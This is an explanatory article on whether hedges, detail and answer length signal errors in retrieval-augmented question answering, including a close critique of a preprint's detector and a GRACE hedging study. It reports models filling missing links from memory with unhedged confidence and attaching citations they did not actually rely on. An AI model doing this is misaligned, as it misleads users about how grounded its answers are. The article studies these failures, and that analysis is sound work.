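# Can Hedging Words and Answer Length Predict Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering?

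## How retrieved answers are produced and how a warning sign is tested

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retrieval program fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Search engines use RAG to produce the written summaries above their links, and companies use it to let people question internal documents. Errors remain common, and a false answer can look as polished as a true one. But some answers contain "probably" or "I believe", while others include many names and dates or run to several paragraphs when one line would be enough. A surface signal is any such feature that a program or a reader can detect from the text of an answer alone. Engineers would like to use surface signals to catch wrong answers, and researchers have tested whether that works.

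### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). Before anyone asks a question, an operator splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. The retriever compares the question with the index and returns the few passages that match best. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in RAG systems, used Wikipedia as the collection, kept three passages per question, and ran two retrievers: BM25, which scores word overlap, and Contriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning. After retrieval, the system puts the passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin."

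Liu and colleagues graded each answer by checking whether it contained an accepted answer anywhere in its text. Under that rule, "Berlin", "It is probably Berlin" and a rambling reply that mentions Berlin, Bonn and Munich all get the same mark. The rule can therefore make length look like a sign of accuracy.

The process can fail in three ways. In the first, the passages lack the answer, as when the retriever returns an article on Berlin's nightlife that never says the city is the capital. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition of this condition. Passages are sufficient for a question if a plausible answer can be inferred from them, by combining statements if necessary but without guessing at missing links. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if another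 statement says that all her children were born there. The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition automatically, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. They also tested MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. By the automatic rating, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of its questions, even though the benchmark itself supplies the passages.

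Passages can also be wrong. An encyclopedia page from 1985 gives Bonn as the West German capital, and a model that follows it answers "Bonn" when asked for Germany's capital today. Liu and colleagues call a passage counterfactual if it supports an incorrect answer and gold if it supports the correct one. Passages that share the topic but don't settle the question are relevant, and the rest are irrelevant. Joren and colleagues count a counterfactual passage as sufficient because it contains a plausible answer. They defined sufficiency this way so that a live system could apply the test without an answer key.

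Finally, the model may ignore or misread the right passage even when it is in the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers that small models gave when the passage contained the correct answer. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, another 24% were hedged refusals. Cautious wording can therefore appear even when the evidence is in the prompt. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes subtler misreadings, in which the model picks the wrong name from a list, gets a comparison such as "who is younger?" wrong, or gives "1922" when the answer should be a decade. The error categories in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) include abstention failure, where the model answers when it should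 have declined.

Published counts differ on how errors divide between retrieval and generation. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) traced 149 of 200 wrong answers, or 74.5%, to a retriever that had missed the evidence. *FAIR-RAG* attributed 32.5% of errors to retrieval and 31.0% to generation, though the retrieval share rose to 47% on a set of trivia questions about obscure facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributed 40.9% to retrieval and 30.9% to generation. The systems, question sets and category boundaries all differ, so none of these figures is a general rate. A warning sign that works on one system may fail on another with a different mix of errors.

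In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieving more passages made the evidence more likely to reach the model, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell. The paper also distinguishes packing failures, in which the evidence is left out of the final prompt.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes two scores for diagnosing errors. Context recall measures whether the passages contain the information needed to answer, and faithfulness measures whether they support the answer given. Low recall points to a retrieval error, whatever the faithfulness. Adequate recall with low faithfulness points to a generation error. If both are adequate, the error is attributed to the answer key or the judge, and a person checks. This rule fails when the passages conflict. If one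 passage gives Berlin and another gives Bonn, the answer "Bonn" can score well on both measures and still be false.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

An answer is correct if it is true, and grounded if the retrieved passages support it. It can be one without the other.

If the retriever returns only the nightlife article, "Berlin" is correct but ungrounded. The model has drawn on its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. They think memory explains most of this, since the models also answer many of the questions correctly closed-book (without passages). The other causes they found were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, passages that supplied the one link the model was missing, and some mistakes by the automatic rater. *The Deterministic Horizon*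 points out that a correct answer from memory hides a fault, because nobody notices that the model ignored its passages.

A citation does not show that the model took its answer from the cited passage. If a passage names Berlin as Germany's capital and the answer cites it, the model may have used the passage, or it may have already known the answer and attached a matching source. Wallat and colleagues call attaching a source in this way post-rationalization, and they report that up to 57% of citations did not genuinely depend on the cited document. The answer reads the same either way, so no surface signal can reveal which process produced it.

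Training for accuracy has not solved the problem of post-rationalized citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with their base models on four datasets. The agents' developers had trained them with rewards for correct final answers. The rate of post-rationalized citations did not change detectably in eleven of the twelve comparisons and rose by 3.0 percentage points in the other.

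An answer can also be grounded in its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Retrieval had found a relevant page and the models had reproduced it accurately, so comparing the answer with its source would not have revealed the error. Anyone testing a warning sign must therefore decide whether it should detect false answers or unsupported ones.

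### Hedges, specificity and length

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I believe". The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term in the 1970s for expressions that loosen membership in a category, as in "a tomato is kind of a vegetable". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) groups the devices that later linguists described into weakeners and strengtheners. Weakeners lower the speaker's commitment and include approximators ("about", "somewhat") and plausibility shields ("I think"). Strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that the claim is true. Phrases that give a source can weaken or strengthen a claim. An answer from retrieved passages may well begin "according to the document", so a program that counts hedges needs a rule for classifying that phrase.

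Hedge detectors can be very simple. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) used language models to decide which papers belonged in drug reviews, and its detector was a list of ten expressions, including "might", "could be" and "hard to say". Any match sent the paper to a second check. Such a list misses "probably" and wrongly flags "the law could be amended by a simple majority", which expresses no doubt.

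Even a perfect detector of hedging words would pick up more than doubt. In their review of the linguistics in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain that people also hedge to be polite, to defer to someone of higher status, or to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. They also found that commercial models changed how they expressed uncertainty when the prompt gave them a role, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, even though the questions stayed the same. It helps to separate unelicited hedging, which a model produces by itself, from elicited hedging, which the prompt asks for, because a prompt that requests caution may change how often hedges appear without changing which answers are wrong.

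Specificity is the amount of concrete detail in an answer. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, measures it as the share of named entities and numerals, and combines it with hedges, length and other features in a single detector. Counted by words, "Berlin has been the capital of Germany since 1990" has a specificity of one third, because three of its nine words are names or numbers. "It is a large city in the east" scores zero. Length is easier to compute, but researchers must choose between the raw word count and the distance from a typical answer's length. Lathkar treats both unusually short and unusually long answers as suspicious.

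### Why builders reach for wording

Other confidence signals don't depend on the answer's wording. One is stated numerical confidence, a number such as 80% that the model gives only when the prompt asks how sure it is. Most research on how models express uncertainty has used this approach. In the 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% of methods used numbers, and only 19% considered markers of doubt that fit naturally into the answer.

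Internal signals come from the computation that produces the text. The best known is token probability, the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it generated. Sampling methods instead ask the model the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree.

| Signal | What it reads | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface signal | Wording of one answer | Almost none | The answer |
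| Stated numerical confidence | A number the model adds | A slightly longer prompt and output | Control of the prompt |
| Token probability | Probabilities behind the text | Little | Model internals, or a service that reveals them |
| Agreement between samples | Many answers to one question | About tenfold for ten samples | Freedom to repeat the question |

Developers often rent models from commercial services. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) note in *SELFDOUBT* that these services do not reveal token probabilities for the reasoning that their models write before answering. Repeated sampling is still possible, but the methods they review multiply the cost by 10 to 20, and one pass of a reasoning model can already run to thousands of tokens. Matching words against a list needs only one answer and takes a fraction of a second. Their own method also matches words, but it reads the model's reasoning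 and combines the count with a stated confidence, so its results do not carry over directly to systems where only the final answer is visible.

### Measuring a warning sign

A useful warning sign should be stronger on wrong answers than on right ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the chance that the sign is stronger on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

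Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give right answers the higher doubt scores. Those scores can still help predict errors if the user knows to reverse them.

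Many surface signals only say yes or no, as with "contains a hedge". Most pairs are then ties, and a tie counts as half a win. The arithmetic reduces to a short formula:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and hedges appear in 6 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. Hedges then appear in 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. The same data seem more impressive when grouped by hedging, since 43% of hedged answers are wrong (6 of 14), compared with 16% of unhedged ones (14 of 86). A reader who sees a hedge has good reason to check the answer, but 14 of the 20 errors contain no hedge.

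Hedge coverage is the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge, and it limits how well hedges can predict errors. Even if no right answer contained a hedge, the AUROC could not exceed 0.65 with a coverage of 30%, or 0.525 with a coverage of 5%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence matches the rate of success. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

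ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.3. If it gives ten more at 60% confidence and five are right, the gap for that bin is 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) over all twenty is the average of the two gaps, 0.2, where 0 is the best possible score.

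A signal can score perfectly on one of these measures and fail on the other. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the stated confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose another model is right half the time and states 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with the usual ten bins, all its answers fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 97% and accuracy is 50%, so its ECE is 0.47.

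AUROC suits hedging words better than ECE does, because it only requires ranking answers from less to more doubtful. ECE requires converting the words into probabilities, and people disagree on the conversion. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

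## A direct test of a detector built from surface signals

Lathkar's *Anchored Confabulation*, a single-author preprint from April 2026, comes closest to directly testing whether wording reveals problems in answers based on retrieved passages. Lathkar combined hedges, specificity, length and two other features into one confidence score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,800 questions, using five retrieved passages for each. Lathkar then checked whether low scores identified the questions where the system needed help.

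The questions came from four public datasets that draw on Wikipedia. Natural Questions supplied 500 questions that each need a single fact. HotpotQA supplied 500 and 2WikiMultiHopQA 300, nearly all of which require linking two facts or comparing two things. MuSiQue supplied another 500, which require linking two to four facts. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages and to be "specific and concise". It did not ask for hedging, but it did ask for specificity, which is one of the things the detector measures.

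The detector was meant to save money. A cheap system answered every question first, using passages that matched the question in meaning. If the answer's confidence score fell below 0.65, the question went to a more expensive system that also searched a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany". A smaller model had extracted about 15,000 such facts for each dataset. If low scores marked the wrong answers that the graph could correct, an operator could pay for the graph only when it was likely to help.

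### Five features and a threshold

Each feature has a score, with higher values meaning more confidence. The detector adds up the scores using weights that Lathkar chose by hand:

confidence = 0.30 × hedging + 0.25 × specificity + 0.20 × struggle + 0.15 × entity coverage + 0.10 × length

The hedging score falls when the answer contains phrases such as "I believe", "approximately" or "it is possible that". The specificity score falls when few of the answer's words are names or numerals. The struggle score falls when the answer contains phrases such as "I cannot determine", "it's unclear" or "based on the context". Entity coverage is the share of names in the question that reappear in the answer. The length score falls when an answer is much shorter or longer than the average for its dataset.

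Two of the paper's examples show how the detector can go wrong. When asked when a university was founded, the model replied, "The university was founded in 1876." The detector scored this answer 0.91, although the correct year was 1904. When asked for the capital of a country, the model gave the correct answer but hedged, saying that it "might be Paris" and that it was not completely certain. This answer scored 0.48. The feature scores in this table are illustrative, but they add up to the paper's totals.

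| Feature | Weight | "founded in 1876" (wrong) | "might be Paris" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Specificity | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Struggle | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Entity coverage | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Length | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.91 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the system keeps the answer with the wrong year and requests a second opinion on the answer about Paris. Hedging accounts for 0.30 of the 0.43 difference between their total scores. Without the hedges, the same answer about Paris would have scored 0.78 in this illustration, and the system would have kept it.

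The specificity score can't be the raw share of names and numerals, so the detector presumably rescales that share first. Only one of the six words in "The university was founded in 1876" is a name or numeral, and with a specificity of one sixth, the answer could score at most 0.79 even if every other feature were perfect.

The paper also gives an example of the detector working as intended. When asked the nationality of the director of *Where Eagles Dare*, the model answered that it believed he was British or American but could not determine which. The answer scored 0.52, so the question went to the graph-based system, which correctly answered that the director, Brian G. Hutton, was American.

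### Overall results

Over all four datasets, the detector did no better than guessing. Its AUROC averaged 0.478, ranging from 0.392 on MuSiQue to 0.533 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.036 between the detector's uncertainty score and the need for the graph.

A simple classifier that used only features of the question, such as the number of hops and named entities, did slightly better, reaching 0.537. That is still weak, but it means that signs of doubt in the model's answer were less useful than features of the question.

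The detector flagged 72.2% of questions. The graph-based system improved on the first answer for 56.0% of the flagged questions, compared with 57.7% of all questions, so picking questions at random would have worked very slightly better. Lathkar also simulated other thresholds. The best was 0.90, which sent 98.9% of questions to the graph, so the detector filtered out almost none.

The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.107, but a score can have a low ECE without separating good answers from bad ones.

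Lathkar's explanation is that wording reflects how a model expresses an answer, whereas the need for more retrieval depends on what the passages contain. Lathkar therefore adds a call in which the model rates, from 0 to 1, how well the passages support answering the question. Adding this rating raised the average AUROC only to 0.495. One table lists that figure for the rating, while another lists it for a blend of the rating, the wording score and repeated sampling, so it does not isolate the rating's contribution.

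The rating can be too high on multi-hop questions. Suppose a question asks for the birth year of the director of the studio where an artist recorded a debut album. The passages may cover the artist's records and several studio directors without identifying the studio that made the album. Each passage is on topic, so the model rates the set at 0.7 to 0.9 even though the connecting fact is missing. In the 1876 example, the model rated the passages 0.78 even though they included the university's name but not its founding year.

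According to the paper's text, the rating should therefore help on Natural Questions, where the usual problem is that the passages lack the answer, and do little on HotpotQA. But in the paper's results, adding the rating left AUROC at 0.474 on Natural Questions and raised it from 0.514 to 0.581 on HotpotQA, which is nearly the reverse. Accuracy on Natural Questions improved slightly with the rating, but the system was then sending 99.8% of those questions to the graph.

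For the repeated sampling, the model was instructed to use only the passages and answered each question three times with some randomness. Lathkar then measured how many words the answers shared. Without this instruction, the model could repeat the same answer from memory, and agreement reached about 0.976 on questions that should have gone to the graph. But the instruction also lets the model reply "cannot determine from passages" three times, and the method counts this as high confidence because the answers agree almost perfectly.

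### Question types on which the signal was inverted

The overall average hides large differences between question types. Lathkar reports these on a reversed scale called Parametric Hallucination Confidence, which is the chance that a random question on which the graph helped has a *higher* confidence score than a random question on which it did not. A value above 0.5 means the signal is inverted, so the more confident answers tend to be the ones that need help. Subtracting the value from 1 gives the ordinary AUROC of the detector's doubt.

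| Question type | Questions | Lathkar's scale | Ordinary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, one hop | 500 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| HotpotQA, linking facts | 406 | 0.448 | 0.552 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 94 | 0.686 | 0.314 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, linking facts | 255 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 45 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| MuSiQue, two hops | 264 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| MuSiQue, three hops | 160 | 0.702 | 0.298 |
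| MuSiQue, four hops | 76 | 0.634 | 0.366 |

The signal was clearly inverted for three-hop MuSiQue questions and for HotpotQA comparisons, and less clearly for four-hop questions. These groups contain 330 of the 1,800 questions. For the rest, the score was close to chance.

Lathkar also sorted the answers to each dataset into five equal groups by confidence. On MuSiQue, the share of questions the graph helped with rose from 48% in the least confident group through 50%, 65% and 68% to 71% in the most confident group. A standard detector would have kept the most confident answers, which were the ones the graph most often improved. On Natural Questions, the share stayed between 50% and 62% with no clear trend.

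Lathkar attributes the inversion to how the model handles a missing link. In a typical three-hop question, the passages mention the person at the start of the chain and some possible answers at the end, but not the connection between them. The model has learned many similar connections in training, so it fills the gap from parametric knowledge and states the result without hedging. On two-hop questions the passages more often contain the whole chain, while on four-hop questions the gap may be too large for the model to fill confidently. Among the cheap system's wrong answers, 33% scored above 0.6 on two-hop questions, 48% on three-hop and 30% on four-hop, which fits this account. The paper also reports experiments that add missing facts or remove the passages.

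The inversion on comparison questions seems to have a different cause. When Lathkar scored answers to HotpotQA comparisons using only hedges and specificity, the value on the reversed scale fell from 0.686 to between 0.42 and 0.43, so the inversion disappeared. Lathkar attributes the original value mainly to entity coverage, which measures whether an answer mentions both of the things being compared, so that value is little evidence about hedging. On three-hop questions, the two-feature score still gave 0.613.

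The size of the inversion also varied by model. On three-hop questions it was 0.731 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's larger model, and 0.582 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to chance at 0.527, and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B was below chance at 0.438, so its result was not inverted. Lathkar concludes that more capable models fabricate missing links more confidently. Contrary to that pattern, GPT-4o scored below the less capable Haiku. The Claude figures are based on 160 questions per model, but the GPT-4o figure is based on only 77 and the Llama figure on 32.

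A threshold chosen for one model may also be useless for another. Haiku hedged less than Sonnet, and the same 0.65 threshold flagged only 30% of its answers. The detector made the same decision for both models on 46% of questions, compared with roughly 42% expected by chance given how often it flagged each model.

### A router that learns when to reverse the score

A single threshold works only if low scores predict errors on every kind of question. If high scores predict errors on three-hop questions and scores predict nothing on one-hop questions, no single threshold works for both. Lathkar therefore trained a program to decide when to use the graph, with the wording score as one of its inputs.

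The program used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A decision tree can treat the same score differently depending on another feature, such as the number of hops. Lathkar trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every question had been tested. The combined router reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.478 for the wording score alone.

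Some comparisons between versions of the router show where the improvement came from:

| Inputs | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Features available before the answer | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Wording score, plus the score from sampling and rating | 0.524 | 0.678 |
| All of these | 0.541 | 0.693 |

Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, so a higher wording score always pushes the decision in the same direction. With the same inputs, it barely beat chance. Most of the gain appeared only when the method could fit a relationship that curves or changes direction. This suggests that the wording score contains information that a single threshold cannot use.

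It does not show how much of that information comes from wording. The answer-based inputs also included passage ratings and agreement between samples, both of which require extra model calls. In the combined router, the wording score had a feature importance of 28.4% and the sampling and rating score 27.8%. The rest came from features such as the average length of the retrieved documents. Feature importance measures how much the trees relied on an input, not how well they would have done without it. A fairer test of a surface signal would be to train the same program on the five wording features alone.

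The confidence score also carried little information about whether a question needed the graph. Lathkar estimated the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, at 0.009 bits on Natural Questions and 0.123 bits on three-hop questions. The graph helped on 62.5% of the three-hop questions, so the total uncertainty about whether it was needed was about 0.95 bits. Even where the score was most informative, it removed only about an eighth of the uncertainty, and such estimates tend to be too high in small samples.

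The router's results also differed by question type. It scored 0.759 on HotpotQA questions that link facts, but Lathkar attributes that result to the structure of the questions. It scored 0.669 on three-hop MuSiQue questions, below the 0.702 obtained by reversing the wording score, and 0.513 on Natural Questions. The average across question types, weighted by the number of questions, is about 0.63. The overall score of 0.693 is higher, perhaps partly because the router also learned which types of question benefit most from the graph.

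Lathkar tried writing the reversal as a rule instead of learning it through training. The rule sent questions that link facts to the graph when their answers were confident, and never sent comparison questions there. Its word-overlap score was slightly lower than the simple threshold's, at 0.368 against 0.385. Simple patterns could not reliably recognize the question types, and many comparison questions would have benefited from the graph.

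The router is trained on labelled questions. In this version of the test, its AUROC was 0.506 with 100 questions, 0.607 with 200, and 0.673 with all 1,800. Guessing scores 0.5, so about 62% of the full improvement over chance was achieved with 200 questions. The paper describes 200 questions as enough for 90% of the full result, but that figure is the ratio of the two AUROCs and doesn't subtract the 0.5 expected from guessing.

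The router would save money but not improve accuracy. At its best reported setting, it sent 72% of questions to the graph and scored 0.426. Using the graph for every question scored 0.472, and always choosing the better of the two systems would have scored 0.480.

### A label that does not mean "wrong"

All these AUROC figures depend on what the score was supposed to predict. In Lathkar's main experiments, a question counted as needing help if the graph-based system's answer had a higher word-overlap score than the first answer. That label is reasonable for deciding when to use the graph-based system, but it is a poor measure of whether the first answer was wrong.

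The word-overlap score, known as F1, follows the definition in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading comprehension benchmark. After dropping punctuation and articles, it compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them:

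F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Berlin" and the first system writes "Based on the passages, the capital of Germany is Berlin." Without the articles, that answer has eight words, and one matches. Precision is 1/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.22. If the graph-based system writes "Berlin", its F1 is 1, so the first answer is labeled as needing help, although it was correct. Now suppose the first system writes "Bonn" and the graph-based system writes "Munich". Both score zero, so the graph brought no improvement, and the first answer is labeled as needing no help, although it was wrong.

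The study's scores suggest that both problems were common. The first system's average F1 was 0.392 on HotpotQA, 0.233 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.083 on MuSiQue and 0.070 on Natural Questions. None of its 500 answers to Natural Questions matched a reference exactly. An average of 0.083 on MuSiQue means that at most 16.6% of the answers scored 0.5 or higher. Yet about 40% of MuSiQue questions were labeled as not needing help, and one of the paper's tables describes the answers to such questions as "correct".

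Some of the low scores probably reflect wordy answers more than wrong ones, because this measure favors answers of a few words over full sentences. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.205 on a sample of Natural Questions with the same retrieval system, almost three times Sonnet's score, but it seems unlikely that the much smaller model was three times as accurate.

Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared automatic scores with human judgments and found that exact match and F1 often penalized models unfairly for long answers. Recall, which ignores extra words, matched the human judgments better than any other measure except grading by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, used a language model to grade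 answers in their question-answering tests because F1 mis-scores long answers.

F1 can still work well for comparing average performance between conditions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined how RAG systems deteriorate over several turns of conversation, and scored the same answers with F1 and with a language-model judge. The average drop in one setting was 4.1 points by F1 and 3.8 by the judge, and the two methods agreed closely across combinations of model, dataset and retriever. But Lathkar needed F1 to decide whether each answer was correct, and a few extra words can reverse that label when there is no averaging across questions to reduce the error.

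F1 may also interact with the detector's features. A hedge adds words, which lowers F1 and makes the graph-based answer more likely to score higher. This should have helped the detector, because hedged answers would more often be labeled as needing help. Extra detail could have the opposite effect. If a correct answer adds several names and dates that are missing from the reference, its specificity rises and its F1 falls. The detector would then rate the answer as more confident even though it was labeled as needing help. This could invert the signal even if the model had made no mistake. The published scores don't show how much of the inversion comes from this effect.

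One smaller experiment in the paper did use actual errors as the label. Claude Haiku answered 400 medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, without any retrieved passages, and Lathkar scored the wording of the answers using only hedges and specificity. On the reversed scale, the result was 0.518 for clinical fact questions and 0.492 for questions requiring several steps of reasoning. Neither differed significantly from chance. Lathkar takes this as a sign that the inversion depends on retrieval, but the experiment also changed the model, the subject and the label, so it can't show which change mattered.

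Hedging can do a little better at predicting whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) graded models' answers as right or wrong and found that unelicited hedging separated the two with an AUROC of 0.56, which is weak but in the expected direction. A detector that fails to predict when a graph will help might therefore still provide some information about errors.

### How well the inversion holds up

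Lathkar repeated the three-hop test on 200 new questions from MuSiQue's training set. The value fell from 0.702 to 0.531, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.235). A standard approximation for 200 questions gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.61, which excludes the original 0.702.

Lathkar calls this a weak positive replication because the value was still above 0.5, and attributes the weaker result to the reference answers. These averaged 1.3 words in the new sample and 4.2 in the original, so the first system's sentences had an average F1 of only 0.019. The labels then depended largely on whether the graph-based system happened to produce the exact short answer. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the inversion is sensitive to the format of the benchmark's reference answers, and a warning sign for a live system should not depend on that format.

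Several of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Natural Questions scores 0.423 on the reversed scale in one table and 0.526 in another. The share of original three-hop questions that the graph helps with is 62.5% in one place and 44% in another. When Lathkar applied the full detector to the answers saved from a later experiment, the baseline for the same 160 questions was 0.616 instead of 0.702, which is still an inversion but a smaller one.

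The results for two-hop questions conflict more seriously, because Lathkar argues that the inversion begins at three hops. The main analysis gives 0.528 for two-hop MuSiQue questions, which is close to chance. The later experiment's baseline, which used only hedges and specificity, gives 0.682 for the same number of two-hop questions, with strong statistical significance. By this score, the inversion was stronger for two-hop questions than for three-hop ones. The number of hops may matter less than how Lathkar turned wording into a score.

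The list of struggle phrases is another reason to doubt the score. It includes "based on the context", which often introduces an answer that the model has found in the passages. If the model writes "Based on the context, the capital of Germany is Berlin", the phrase can lower the answer's confidence score by up to 0.20 points. The same answer from memory, with no mention of a source, loses no points, so the detector would score an answer lower because the model had used its evidence.

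This could account for part of the inversion. Lathkar reports that Sonnet used more citing phrases when the passages directly answered the question, and describes this as more hedging. If so, questions with good passages would tend to receive low confidence scores, and questions with a missing link higher ones. The model would then appear confident in wrong answers partly because citations were counted as doubt. Scoring citing phrases separately from real expressions of uncertainty would show how much of the effect remains.

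Other studies separate attribution from uncertainty. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analysed real conversations with language models, records "research suggests" as attribution and "may be" as uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) used a language model to extract hedges and told it to skip phrases such as "historical documentation confirms" and "most biographical accounts indicate". The stated reason was that such phrases are too specific to a particular answer, but the instruction also excludes many references to sources. The distinction matters more than usual in RAG because the prompt tells the model to base its answer on the passages.

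## How often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong

Lathkar's detector combined hedges with four other features, and its labels did not record whether an answer was wrong. A simpler test is to grade the answers, sort them by the hedges they contain and count the errors in each group. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports such a count for a system that answers from retrieved evidence. The system retrieves facts from the knowledge graph Wikidata rather than text passages, but its model still has to combine them with what it learned in training.

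The GRACE benchmark pairs each question with four versions of the evidence. One has the correct facts, one lacks a needed link, one replaces the right answer with a wrong one, and one contains both the right and wrong answers. The development set has 675 questions, or 2,700 question-evidence pairs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each pair in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." The accuracy figures cover only the "as far as I know" part, in which the model answers from its own knowledge.

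| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: right | Llama: answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy falls as the wording becomes more doubtful. An answer with "not sure" was wrong about 70% of the time.

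Most errors, however, contained no doubtful phrase. Qwen made about 993 errors, a total estimated from the percentages. Of these, 141 contained "I believe", "not sure" or a similar phrase (a hedge coverage of 14%), 126 contained "I am confident", and 726 contained no hedge word. Llama made about 977 errors, of which 402 (41%) contained a doubtful phrase. But Llama also used doubtful phrases in 22% of its right answers, compared with 5% for Qwen.

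Treated as a yes/no signal, doubtful wording predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.55 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama. Ranking all four groups from "not sure" (most doubtful) to "I am confident" (least doubtful) raises the AUROC to 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. For Qwen, the presence of a confident phrase is a better signal (0.59) than the presence of a doubtful one, so a detector that only searches for doubtful words would miss the better of the two.

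### Where those hedges came from

The model was instructed to use these hedges, and a separate program chose most of their content. In six separate runs before answering, the model wrote short notes on what it knew about the question. A small neural network, trained on other GRACE questions, then estimated the chance that each note was true, partly from the number of runs that had produced it. The program converted the estimate into a confidence score and the score into a phrase: "I am confident" from 0.8 upward, "I believe" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5. The final prompt listed the notes with their phrases and included an instruction to use matching hedges in the answer.

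The table therefore shows how much of the network's estimate survived in the model's wording, and it says little about doubt that a model expresses by itself. Even the phrases do not stand for fixed probabilities. If p is the estimated chance that a note is true, the score is

confidence = p × U / (p × U + 1 − p)

where U is 2 for a note that helps answer the question and 0.25 for a side fact. A helpful note gets "I am confident" once p reaches 67%, while a side fact needs 94%.

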